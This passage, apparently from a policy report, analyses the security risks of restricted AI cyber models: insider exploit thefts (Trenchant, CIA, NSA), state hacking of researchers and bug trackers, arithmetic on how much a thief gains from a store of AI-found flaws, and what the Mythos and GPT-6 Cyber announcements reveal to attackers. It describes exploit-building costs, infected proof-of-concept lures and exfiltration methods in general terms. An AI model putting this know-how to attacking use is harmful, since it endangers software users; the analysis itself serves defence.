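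Attackers using open-weight models have less of an advantage when exploits are difficult. The open-weight model in the CyberBinGym test built no exploits, and the ones Hacktron tried could not adapt the PHP exploit. An attacker with such a model has an advantage over a defender whose requests are refused, but not over one with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The complaint is therefore strongest for people outside the large organisations, and will grow stronger for everyone as open models improve.

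Defenders also don't need an exploit for every repair, since a maintainer who knows which line is wrong can often fix it after seeing a crash. Exploits are more useful for deciding what to fix first. Deciding this has become a serious problem now that some projects receive far more reports than they can handle. A report with a working exploit is hard to dismiss as a false alarm. If the model refuses to build an exploit, the maintainer may spend a day finding out whether the flaw matters.

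OpenAI replies that a model with fewer safeguards is also more dangerous. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying that such models "carry risks beyond standard model usage", both from people who misuse them and from the models' own behaviour. In the same statement, OpenAI calls wide access for defenders crucial, and in August it said it wanted to reach trusted defenders everywhere before attackers used AI at scale. It therefore shares its critics' aim but disagrees with them about how much checking should come first. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users of Astra, which would answer some of the complaint.

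Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. A bank looking for flaws in its payment system may not want another company to store the results, because a break-in at that company would expose them. But a developer that stores nothing is less likely to recognise an intruder. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reduce this conflict. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic's new system combines zero data retention with automatic monitoring for misuse. OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. These arrangements may let a developer detect an intruder in time to close the account, but if the developer really keeps none of the text, it may still be unable to tell afterwards which flaws the intruder found.

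A rough calculation helps to decide when a control is worth using. On the crude estimate used earlier, an intruder with access to the model finds about 20 flaws. An average early Glasswing partner found about 200 and, if it fixed one in ten, fixed about 20. On these numbers, a control that prevents one intrusion but makes two such partners give up would do more harm than good. Like the earlier calculation about the size of the recipient pool, this one favours the defenders because it counts all flaws alike.

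By this measure the physical key is an easy choice, because it costs little and blocks a common kind of theft. Its main danger is that a user who loses every key and recovery code may also lose the account. The list of approved networks suits a company with an office and a security team, but it would be awkward for a volunteer who works from home and on trains. Excluding individuals from Red is the hardest rule to justify this way. It keeps out people whose identity and work OpenAI could check individually, while an approved company may admit employees and contractors whom OpenAI has never checked.

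## An insider who sold exploits: the Trenchant case

An identity check would not have stopped Peter Williams, because his employer had given him access to everything he stole. Williams was a manager at Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. In October 2025, more than three years after his first theft, he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets that he had sold to a Russian broker.

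### Eight items for a Russian broker

Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's electronic intelligence agency. By 2016 he was working at one of the companies that later became Trenchant. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws heavily on court papers, describes how he approached Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys and resells exploits. He used the false name John Taylor and an encrypted email service.

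| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Williams contacts Operation Zero and agrees to sell "Item 1" for $240,000 |
| December 2023 | He signs a $2 million contract for "Item 2" |
| October 2024 | He becomes general manager; the FBI warns Trenchant that a foreign broker has some of its code |
| June 2025 | He sells "Item 8" for $500,000 |
| 2 July 2025 | FBI agents interview him about the thefts |
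| 6 August 2025 | He confesses in another interview |
| 29 October 2025 | He pleads guilty |
| 24 February 2026 | A judge sentences him to 87 months in prison |

The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) cover seven trade secrets from April 2022 to June 2025 and one more from June to 6 August 2025. Prosecutors have not said publicly which software the items attacked. They call the items "cyber-exploit components", so some may have been parts of an attack rather than complete tools.

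The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Operation Zero paid part of each price at the start and owed him the rest for later support, which included updating an exploit if a fix disabled it. In one contract, Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

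Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. That figure seems to come from an estimate he gave the FBI of what two of the items were worth. Prosecutors asked for the full amount in restitution, but the court ordered $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported.

### How he took them, and who came under suspicion

Trenchant kept its exploits on an air-gapped network, with no internet connection. This prevents remote break-ins, but Williams worked inside the offices. He copied files onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, then moved them to his own computer. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that he removed anything that pointed to him or the company before sending the code on.

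Williams also had "super user" access, which let him see all the data on the network and the logs of what everyone did there. Companies give a few people such access because somebody has to maintain the systems and supervise the products. Theft by these people is hard to notice because opening secret files is part of their job. Williams also stole infrequently, taking on average one item every five months.

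Trenchant learned of the loss from the FBI and confirmed that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. It then opened an inquiry and had Williams supervise the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in and reported only one breach, by a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

In February 2025, Williams told a Trenchant developer on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant suspended the developer and later fired him. The developer told TechCrunch that he learned only from colleagues that he was suspected of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's actions. But Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer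 Sentenced* notes that the court documents don't address whether Williams deliberately directed suspicion at him.

Williams kept selling even after he recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had sold to the Russians. In July 2025 he told FBI agents that an insider could have copied the files to an external device, which was what he had done. By his August interview, the agents had his contracts and the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments.

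### What happened to the stolen code

The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury said the firm had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (quoted in The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US*). When Williams pleaded guilty, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims" (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). No victim has been publicly identified. Williams's lawyer argued that his client had chosen the products least likely to cause harm.

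Press reports have linked Trenchant to Coruna, a collection of 23 iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use by a surveillance company's customer in February 2025, by suspected Russian spies attacking Ukrainians that summer, and by criminals in China by the end of the year. Google does not name the developer and says it is unclear how the exploits spread. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The suggestion that Williams was the source is speculation.

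### The CIA and NSA tools

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In April 2016, after a feud with a colleague, his managers took away some of his administrator rights. On 20 April he used access he still had to restore a server to a saved state from before he lost those rights. He copied backup files, then undid the restoration and deleted logs to hide what he had done.

Schulte gave the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017, 321 days after the theft. A CIA task force later wrote that the agency had not known of the loss until then, and might still not have known if a hostile state had taken the files and not published them. WikiLeaks held back most of the code, but within ten days Cisco had used the published documents to find a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches, and it did not yet have a fix. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte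 to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

The Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in August 2016. The newest files in the first batch dated from autumn 2013, so somebody may have held them for almost three years. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, the exploit that the WannaCry worm used 28 days later to infect more than 200,000 computers.

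Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. Investigators suspected Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home huge amounts of secret material over about 20 years. He pleaded guilty to keeping such material, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to the group. In 2016, Reuters reported another theory, that an NSA operator had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer and soon admitted it. If that theory is right, the leak involved no disloyal insider, and the NSA knew of the danger long before the public did.

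The tools may also have reached outsiders more than once. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some of them by March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack.

| Case | Earliest possible or known theft | When the owner learned of it | Interval |
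|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | April 2022 | October 2024, from the FBI | 30 months |
| Schulte | 20 April 2016 | 7 March 2017, from WikiLeaks | 10½ months |
| Shadow Brokers | Autumn 2013 | August 2016 at the latest | Up to 34 months |

The 30 months for Williams are counted from his first theft. The component the FBI traced may have been one he stole later, which would make its interval shorter.

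### Why silence is weak evidence

All three intervals could be longer than a defender-only window of a few months. A developer could see no sign of a leak by the end of that period, then learn two years later that there had been one.

A rough calculation shows that the lack of a reported theft during a defender-only release is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose that half of all insider thefts are discovered within 10½ months, the shortest interval in the table, and that the chance of discovery is the same every month. That chance is then about 6.4% a month. If a theft happens halfway through a six-month window, three months remain to discover it, so the chance of finding it before the window ends is 1 − 0.936³, or about 18%. For a theft halfway through a 13-day window like Gemini 4 Carbon's, the chance is about 1%.

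The earlier estimate, based on Microsoft's programme, was a 16% chance of a leak among 200 firms in six months. At that rate, 160 of 1,000 such periods would have a leak, and the developer would discover about 29 of those leaks before the six months ended. To the developer, the other 131 periods would look the same as the 840 without a leak. A developer that has found nothing after six months should therefore lower its estimate only from 16% to about 14%.

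Three cases are too few to establish how quickly thefts are usually discovered. They exclude thefts that nobody has discovered, which would make the typical interval longer, and thefts that an employer caught within days and never announced, which would make it shorter. But in the Williams and Schulte cases, the owner learned of the loss from outside. The Discord group seems to have become known only because somebody involved talked to a reporter, which a person selling exploits would be unlikely to do.

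### Which measures would have helped

Splitting access means giving each employee access only to the material they need. Trenchant apparently did this for its developers. Lawfare cites a TechCrunch report that the company had separate teams for different products, and the fired developer's account fits that. The split did not restrict Williams, who could have supervised the teams without being able to copy their code. The remedy would have been to apply the rule to managers too. Splitting access would also have reduced the CIA's loss. The task force found that the agency did not keep most of its sensitive tools separate from one another.

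An alarm for bulk copying might have caught Schulte, who took large backup files, but it would probably have missed Williams, who took one item at a time. An alarm for any copying to a portable drive would have suited both cases better. The alarm also has to go to someone other than the suspect. Williams could read Trenchant's logs and Schulte could delete some of the CIA's, so the records needed to be on a system that neither man controlled.

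Under a two-person rule, a colleague must approve every transfer out of the secure network. This looks like the strongest measure against Williams, who would have needed an accomplice or a believable excuse for each of the eight items. It works only if the computers block copying without that approval, since Williams was already breaking written rules. To work against Schulte, the rule would have had to cover restoring and copying backups.

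Screening would have helped least, because Williams and Schulte had both worked for intelligence agencies, and Williams had been with Trenchant or its predecessor for about six years before his first known theft. Checking Williams's spending might not have revealed much either, because he spent about $1.3 million on luxuries while his job paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years. Schulte's managers noticed a problem and reduced his access, but he kept enough to undo the change.

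Trenchant could have shortened the case by having someone outside the unit investigate. Williams sold Item 8 during the ten months between the FBI's warning and his confession. An outside investigator might not have identified him quickly, but would have had reason to treat him as a suspect.

These measures are harder to judge against the Shadow Brokers case. Limits on portable drives would not have prevented the leak if an operator left the tools on a remote computer.

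### Stealing exploits and using a model to make them

Once Williams had copied an exploit, he no longer needed Trenchant's network to sell it. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so an insider can use it only through an account that the developer can close. A dishonest administrator at a bank that uses the model may be able to delete the bank's logs but not those kept by Anthropic or OpenAI, which provides some of the independent record-keeping that Trenchant lacked.

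But the findings that a recipient has already saved are much like Trenchant's store of exploits. An employee of a Glasswing partner could copy the partner's list of flaws without using the model again, so the developer's records would not show the theft. The partner can reduce the damage by fixing the flaws, whereas Trenchant's products were useful only while the flaws stayed open. A buyer who knows that a fix is due in 30 days will presumably pay less, but may also attack sooner.

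The hosted model is more dangerous in another way, because an insider can use it to make new exploits. In Anthropic's Windows test, Mythos Preview built as many exploits as the number of items Williams stole in more than three years, though they were probably worth far less because Microsoft had already fixed the flaws. An insider with such a model could also choose targets for a buyer and try to replace each exploit when a fix disabled it. Operation Zero was paying Williams for that kind of support.

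## State hackers who target security researchers and bug records

Williams could copy exploits because he worked at Trenchant. An intelligence service without such an insider can break into the computers of security researchers, or into the databases where software makers record flaws. One break-in may reveal dozens of unfixed flaws.

Software makers keep bug records in a bug tracker, a database with an entry for each fault. Anyone can read most entries in an open-source project's tracker, but only a few people can see those about unfixed security flaws. These restricted entries often contain the input that triggers the flaw and the developers' notes on how serious it is, so a thief doesn't have to find the flaw or check that it is real. The notes may also show when the maker expects to fix the flaw. A researcher's laptop is valuable to a thief because it may hold similar details about flaws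 in several companies' products, as well as passwords to their trackers.

### The false researchers

In mid-2020, hackers began posing as security researchers on Twitter. Google's Threat Analysis Group disclosed the campaign on 25 January 2021 in *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) and attributed it to a group backed by the North Korean government. Microsoft, which called the group ZINC, also traced the attacks to North Korea.

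The hackers shared other people's good work and wrote about known flaws on their own blog, where real researchers contributed guest articles without knowing who ran the blog. The group's Twitter accounts had about 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers. On 14 January 2021 the group posted a fake video of an exploit for a recently fixed flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. When viewers pointed out the fakery, the group used a second account to insist that the video was real.

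Once a researcher had replied to their messages, the hackers proposed working on a flaw together. They then sent a project for Visual Studio, a Microsoft tool for writing programs. It contained the exploit source code the researcher expected, along with hidden malware. The malware started when the researcher built the project, which means turning the source code into a program, so it would infect the computer even if the researcher never ran the exploit.

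Other victims only visited the blog. According to Microsoft, the hackers posted a link on 14 October 2020 to an article about exploiting a type of bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Some researchers who followed such links in Chrome between 19 and 21 October soon had the group's malware on their machines. Weidemann notes that victims of the blog were running fully updated versions of Windows 10 and Chrome. The hackers may therefore have used either a zero-day or a flaw whose fix had not yet reached users, but neither Microsoft nor Google could prove it.

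The malware contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds, and in some cases the hackers listed all the files on the disk and took screenshots. Microsoft thought they were probably after security research. Neither company said which findings the hackers obtained, if any, so outsiders can't estimate how many secret flaws they learned about.

The group probably came back in 2023. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes hackers who talked with one researcher on X for months about shared interests. After such conversations, they moved to an encrypted messaging app and sent a file that exploited at least one zero-day in a popular program, which its maker fixed on 12 September. They had also published a tool on GitHub a year earlier that downloaded debugging symbols, the names that help researchers read compiled programs, but could also download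 and run any code the hackers chose.

A zero-day loses much of its value once a victim notices it, and security researchers are more likely to notice than most people. The hackers presumably expected to gain more from the researchers' computers than they risked losing.

### Infected exploit code in 2025 and 2026

Later attackers have reached researchers without months of conversation. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security firm Sekoia, identifies at least seven GitHub pages that offered exploit code for recently disclosed flaws, the first in November 2025. The visible code looked harmless, but installing it also installed a package that required a second package, which contained the malware.

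The malware ran only when the exploit file was present under the expected name, so an automated test of the package alone found nothing. It stole browser passwords, text files and records of typed commands. One of the packages had about 2,400 downloads by people or automated systems, though a download doesn't show that the malware ran. YesWeHack, which writes tests for newly disclosed flaws, found the campaign after a GitHub user suggested one of the infected exploits to it. The user probably meant to help and didn't know about the malware.

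This approach exploits the rush after a critical flaw is disclosed, when security companies hurry to build a test for it and often start from somebody else's proof of concept. YesWeHack and Sekoia attribute all seven pages to one actor, which their report calls a cybercriminal, and do not name a state. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) reports a similar trick aimed at developers and security administrators, in which the descriptions of the fake exploits appeared to be AI-written. The problem is common enough that El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, in *SecurePoC*, studied how to recognise such code.

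North Korean hackers still combine social engineering with zero-days. SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks* describes a 2026 campaign in which the Lazarus group used fake job offers and a Windows zero-day to target defence companies, mainly in aerospace and aviation, not security researchers.

No campaign aimed specifically at recipients of restricted AI models seems to have become public. The recipients would be obvious targets, since Anthropic published the names of its launch partners and their employees are easy to find on professional networks. A security engineer whose online profile mentions using Mythos Preview gives a hacker a reason to make contact and something to talk about.

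### A year inside F5

Hackers can learn about a company's unfixed flaws by breaking into its systems. F5 makes BIG-IP, equipment and software that large organisations use to distribute traffic to their applications and control access to them. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports that F5 detected an intruder on 9 August 2025 and announced the theft on 15 October. The intruder, whom F5 described as a state actor, had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on.

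According to Arctic Wolf's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Containing Undisclosed Vulnerabilities Stolen by Nation-State Threat Actor*, the intruder reached both F5's development system for BIG-IP and the system where its engineers share knowledge. BeyondMachines cites a Bloomberg report that the hackers belonged to UNC5221, a group linked to China, and had been inside for at least 12 months before F5 noticed. If the timing is right, they could have been reading about new flaws since August 2024.

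F5 released updates on the day of the announcement. Its quarterly security notice listed 44 flaws, including those the hackers had stolen information about. CISA warned of an "imminent threat" to federal networks. Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA gave agencies until 22 October to install the updates and until 29 October to report what they had done. The directive covered only federal agencies, but Unit 42's *Threat Brief* reports more than 600,000 internet-facing hosts behind BIG-IP systems.

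F5's customers therefore went 67 days without knowing that a state had details of flaws in their equipment. An earlier announcement would have let them restrict access to the equipment. But it would also have shown other attackers where to look before F5 had the fixes ready, and might have prompted the thieves to use the flaws while they still could. In September, the US Justice Department approved a delay, according to F5's filing.

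It is not publicly known whether the thieves used the flaws. Hive Pro's *F5 BIG-IP Breach* notes that nobody had observed attacks when F5 discovered the theft. Later attacks would be hard to attribute, because the updates let anyone learn about the same flaws from 15 October onward.

F5 can fix the flaws the hackers learned about, but it can't undo the theft of its source code. An attacker with a capable AI model can search that code for flaws F5 doesn't know about, and repeat the search whenever a better model appears. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that independent reviews found no evidence that the hackers altered F5's software. The hackers did take configuration details for some customers, which could help them plan attacks on those organisations.

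### How long Mozilla's stolen flaws stayed open

F5 did not publish how long each flaw remained unfixed after the thieves read about it. Mozilla published this information after a similar theft in 2015, but did not name the attacker, who may not have worked for a state.

The attacker got into Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, through the account of a user who could see its hidden entries. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that this user had apparently used the same password on another website, which was breached. The earliest confirmed access was in September 2014, and there are signs that the attacker may have had access a year earlier.

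Bugzilla logged which entries the attacker opened and when. Of the 185 hidden entries the attacker opened, 110 had nothing to do with software security, 22 described minor flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws in the current Firefox when the attacker read about them, but not the other ten. In the table, a flaw-day is one day on which the attacker knew of one severe flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed.

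| Severe flaws still open | Days until the fix, for each flaw | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 7 | Up to 14 |
| 5 | 7 to 36 | 35–180 |
| 1 | 131 | 131 |
| 1 | 157 | 157 |
| 1 | 335 | 335 |
| Total: 10 | – | 658–817 |

The ten flaws were open for an average of 66 to 82 days, but seven of them were open for no more than 36 days. The other three were open for a combined 623 days, at least three-quarters of the total for all ten. If Mozilla had fixed those three within 36 days too, the total would have fallen by at least 515 days. These figures exclude the time users took to install the fixes.

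The attacker is known to have exploited only one of the ten flaws, and it was not among the three that took longest to fix. Mozilla fixed it on 6 August 2015, at most 36 days after the attacker had read about it, so it contributed no more than about 5% of the exposure. Someone had been using it on a Russian news site to collect private data from visitors. Reuters' *Mozilla says hackers stole information from Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the flaw let attackers search for sensitive files and upload them to a server. Flaw-days measure opportunity, and an attacker may prefer a flaw that is easy to use to one that stays open for a year. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine, but this does not rule out undetected attacks.

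Mozilla released a version of Firefox on 27 August that fixed all the remaining flaws, then announced the theft on 4 September. It said it was reducing how many people could see hidden entries and how much each could do. It also made those people change their passwords and use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A second factor would probably have stopped someone who had only a reused password.

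### FireEye publishes its countermeasures

The American security company FireEye announced on 8 December 2020 that state hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. Five days later it disclosed that hackers had been breaking into organisations through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software, which was also how they had broken into FireEye. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

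FireEye did not know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them. When it announced the theft, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that let security products recognise the tools. It also listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could fix those first. It said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the stolen tools.

This was a good response because it made the tools less useful to anyone who had them, including people to whom the thieves might pass them on. It also revealed little, since none of the tools relied on a zero-day and the list covered only flaws that already had fixes. The tools did become less useful for FireEye's own tests, because its customers' products could now recognise them.

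F5 could not have done the same in August 2025. A rule that recognises an attack on an unfixed flaw gives other attackers a clue about the flaw, as in the dispute over Cloudflare's filter for PHP. A company that loses unfixed findings can publish general advice, such as keeping the administration page off the internet, but it can't safely publish much more until it finishes the fixes. A developer that loses findings from an AI model would be in the same position, except that other people would have to make most of the fixes.

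### The growing backlog of AI findings

Mozilla's tracker and F5's systems held records of flaws in each organization's own products. An AI developer that searches other people's software collects records of flaws in hundreds of projects, and adds new ones faster than the projects can fix them. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved the figures from Anthropic's dashboard for 22 May. The table compares them with Anthropic's latest figures.

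| Flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. They were already short of time in May. A report reposted on longform.social quotes Anthropic as saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

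Anthropic also has findings it has not reported. By May, according to a copy of Anthropic's update, Mythos Preview had found, by its own estimate, 23,019 flaws in open-source software, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic had reported about 7% of the total. Many of the rest will turn out to be minor, duplicates or mistakes, but no maintainer is working on a fix for any real flaws among them.

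In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic withholds the details and expects the public to trust it. The requests to slow down partly explain the low number. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but Schneier's objection still matters because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 4,458 flaws would be useful to a thief.

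### What a thief could take from such a store

A simple model gives an idea of the loss. Let r be the number of findings added to a store each day, and w the number of days that each one stays secret and unfixed. On an average day the store then holds r × w open findings. Some are new and some are almost fixed, so they have w/2 days left on average. A thief who copies the store once gains this many flaw-days:

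r × w × w/2 = r × w²/2

Anthropic has been reporting about 21 findings a day and normally publishes them after 90 days. Since maintainers fix few of them, the average finding stays secret for close to 90 days. The store would then hold about 1,900 secret findings, and one theft would expose them for about 86,000 flaw-days. Roughly a third of the flaws reported in May were of high or critical severity, so severe flaws would account for about 29,000 of those flaw-days. That severe-flaw total is 35 to 44 times the loss from Mozilla's tracker, although Mozilla's attacker had access for about a year.

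The comparison is rough. No attacker could use 1,900 flaws, and many of them are in little-used projects. The 90-day deadline also limits what the thief gains, because everyone can read about a flaw once it is published, whether or not it has a fix. But the thief can choose the few findings that suit a particular target from all 680 projects, and somebody has already checked many of the findings.

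Under this formula, the loss from a theft depends more strongly on repair time than on the number of findings that come in each day. Doubling the daily findings doubles the loss, while halving the repair time cuts it to a quarter, because the store then holds half as many findings and each has half as long left before it is fixed. Publishing findings sooner without a fix would also shorten w, but it would only give the flaws to everyone else.

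An intruder who stays can read each new finding as it arrives and use it for its full w days. Every extra day inside adds another r × w flaw-days, so the loss doubles after w/2 days. For Anthropic's store that would take 45 days, and F5's intruders reportedly stayed for at least a year. Noticing an intruder quickly is therefore about as important as fixing quickly. Mozilla's log of who opened which entry would help with both, because the owner could use it to spot unusual reading and, after a theft, to decide which fixes to finish first.

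### Fewer stores or more?

A single large store of findings attracts capable attackers, but a developer such as Anthropic can afford a security team, which a volunteer project can't. That favours keeping findings with the developer, but a maintainer has to receive a report before fixing the flaw. Each reported finding therefore exists in at least two places, and a thief who wants only that flaw can target the less secure one.

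The recipients of restricted models have their own bug records. The average early Glasswing partner found about 200 serious flaws, nearly four times the number of severe flaws that Mozilla's attacker read about. A large company may fix its own code faster than volunteers can, but its records may also include flaws in its suppliers' software, which it can't fix itself.

Developers could send reports only as fast as maintainers can handle them, as some maintainers have asked. This would keep findings out of poorly protected trackers until someone is ready to act on them. But an attacker could find a flaw independently while the report waits, so developers should still report the most serious flaws immediately.

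A developer could also reduce the loss by keeping only a short description of each flaw and deleting the working exploit, since the model can usually rebuild it when the maintainer is ready. This would hinder buyers and criminal groups that lack a strong model, but a state with its own could rebuild the exploit from the description just as easily.

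## What an announcement tells rivals and attackers: Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber

Readers of a developer's announcement usually learn only that the flaws exist, while a thief who copies a store of findings learns what they are. But anyone can read the announcement the day it is published, without breaking into anything.

### Why a result helps without the details

An existence proof here is a public result showing that something can be done. Searching for a flaw can be expensive and turn up nothing, so an attacker has to guess beforehand whether the search will be profitable. If p is the chance of success, V the value of the exploit and C the cost of the search, it is profitable on average when p × V is greater than C.

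Suppose an exploit is worth $70,000 and the search costs $20,000. An attacker who puts the chance of success at 10% expects a return of $7,000, so they don't search. If an announcement raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return is $35,000 and the search is worthwhile, even though the attacker still knows nothing about the flaw.

Many announcements also lower C. An attacker who knows the product and the type of flaw knows which code to read and what to look for. If the flaw is decades old, code that people assumed was safe becomes worth searching again. A published cost and method save the attacker some trial and error.

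An announcement tells a rival developer that a model can do this work and roughly how well, but the rival then needs months and a great deal of computing power to train its own. An attacker who already has a good model can act on the announcement the same day, though it makes only the product it names a better target. The rival's slower response matters more in the end if many people can use the resulting model.

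### What Anthropic published about Mythos

Fortune first revealed Mythos on 26 March 2026, drawing on a draft of Anthropic's announcement. According to the draft, the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, and Anthropic planned to give it to defenders first. Rivals therefore had 12 days' notice of the launch, but the draft did not point attackers to any product to search.

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April was much more specific:

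| Product | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw in the networking code that lets an outsider crash the machine; a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old flaw that earlier automated tools had missed |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A 17-year-old flaw in file sharing that gives an outsider full control |
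| Linux kernel | Several exploits that give an ordinary user full control; other flaws that the model could trigger remotely but not exploit |
| Firefox | 181 working exploits, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6 |

The Firefox comparison was probably the most useful to rivals. Anthropic had written in an earlier post about Opus 4.6 and Firefox that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. The new figures showed that one more model release could remove much of that difference.

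The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws already had fixes, so anyone could have studied them anyway. Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, which it said made up more than 99% of the flaws the model had found.

### Proving possession with a hash

Anthropic published hashes for some of these findings. SHA-256, a common method of computing a hash, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello" with a capital letter gives a completely different code, beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

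A finder can therefore write a report on a flaw in April, publish only its hash, and publish the report in July once a fix is out. Anyone can then hash the report and, if the result matches the April hash, know that the finder had exactly that text in April.

Publishing the hash of a short text is unsafe because an attacker can guess the text. If the hidden text were only the name of the faulty file, the attacker could hash every file name in the Linux kernel in about a second and look for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and revealing the number with the report.

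A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real. Others can check that only after the finder publishes the report, by testing the April version of the software. A dishonest finder could also publish the hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Readers should therefore ask what happened to every hash, including those the finder never explains.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Cyber

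In August, OpenAI revealed little about where its model had found flaws. The Hacker News listed three critical flaws in "a popular database" and the more than 400 in an unnamed kernel. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) explains that OpenAI was still working with partners to get the flaws fixed.

On 4 November OpenAI described in detail a search of the Linux kernel, and the next day it announced GPT-6 Cyber, the model that had done the search. The table combines figures from Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The last cost is the $1,213,430 total minus the other three.

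| Stage | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach | 5,034 targets with 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel | $3,426 |
| Look for flaws in it (12 hours) | 2,308 possible flaws | $316,549 |
| Try to trigger each one on an isolated machine (30 hours) | 1,724 reproduced | $73,330 |
| Build exploits, write patches and the rest | 1,169 exploits for full control, using 948 different flaws | About $820,000 |

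An attacker learns from this that choosing where to look costs almost nothing, and that three-quarters of the model's leads produced a reproducible flaw. The average cost per exploit was about $1,280. OpenAI compared this with two hacking contests that had paid $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind. The comparison makes the search look extremely profitable, and although no buyer would pay those prices for all 948 exploits, an attacker might need only one.

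The method is less effective without GPT-6 Cyber. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws with the same system, about a sixth as many as GPT-6 Cyber. All these exploits also require an account or a running program on the target machine.

OpenAI withheld the details of the individual flaws and of ten exploitation techniques that were new to its own researchers and the outside experts it consulted. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* does name some general kinds of technique, such as attacks that change only a program's data.

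The Firefox announcement was less detailed. OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity. It also disclosed that it had used GPT-6 Cyber with other models to build exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library. The flaw could let an attacker run code remotely in affected applications.

### How many of the flaws had fixes

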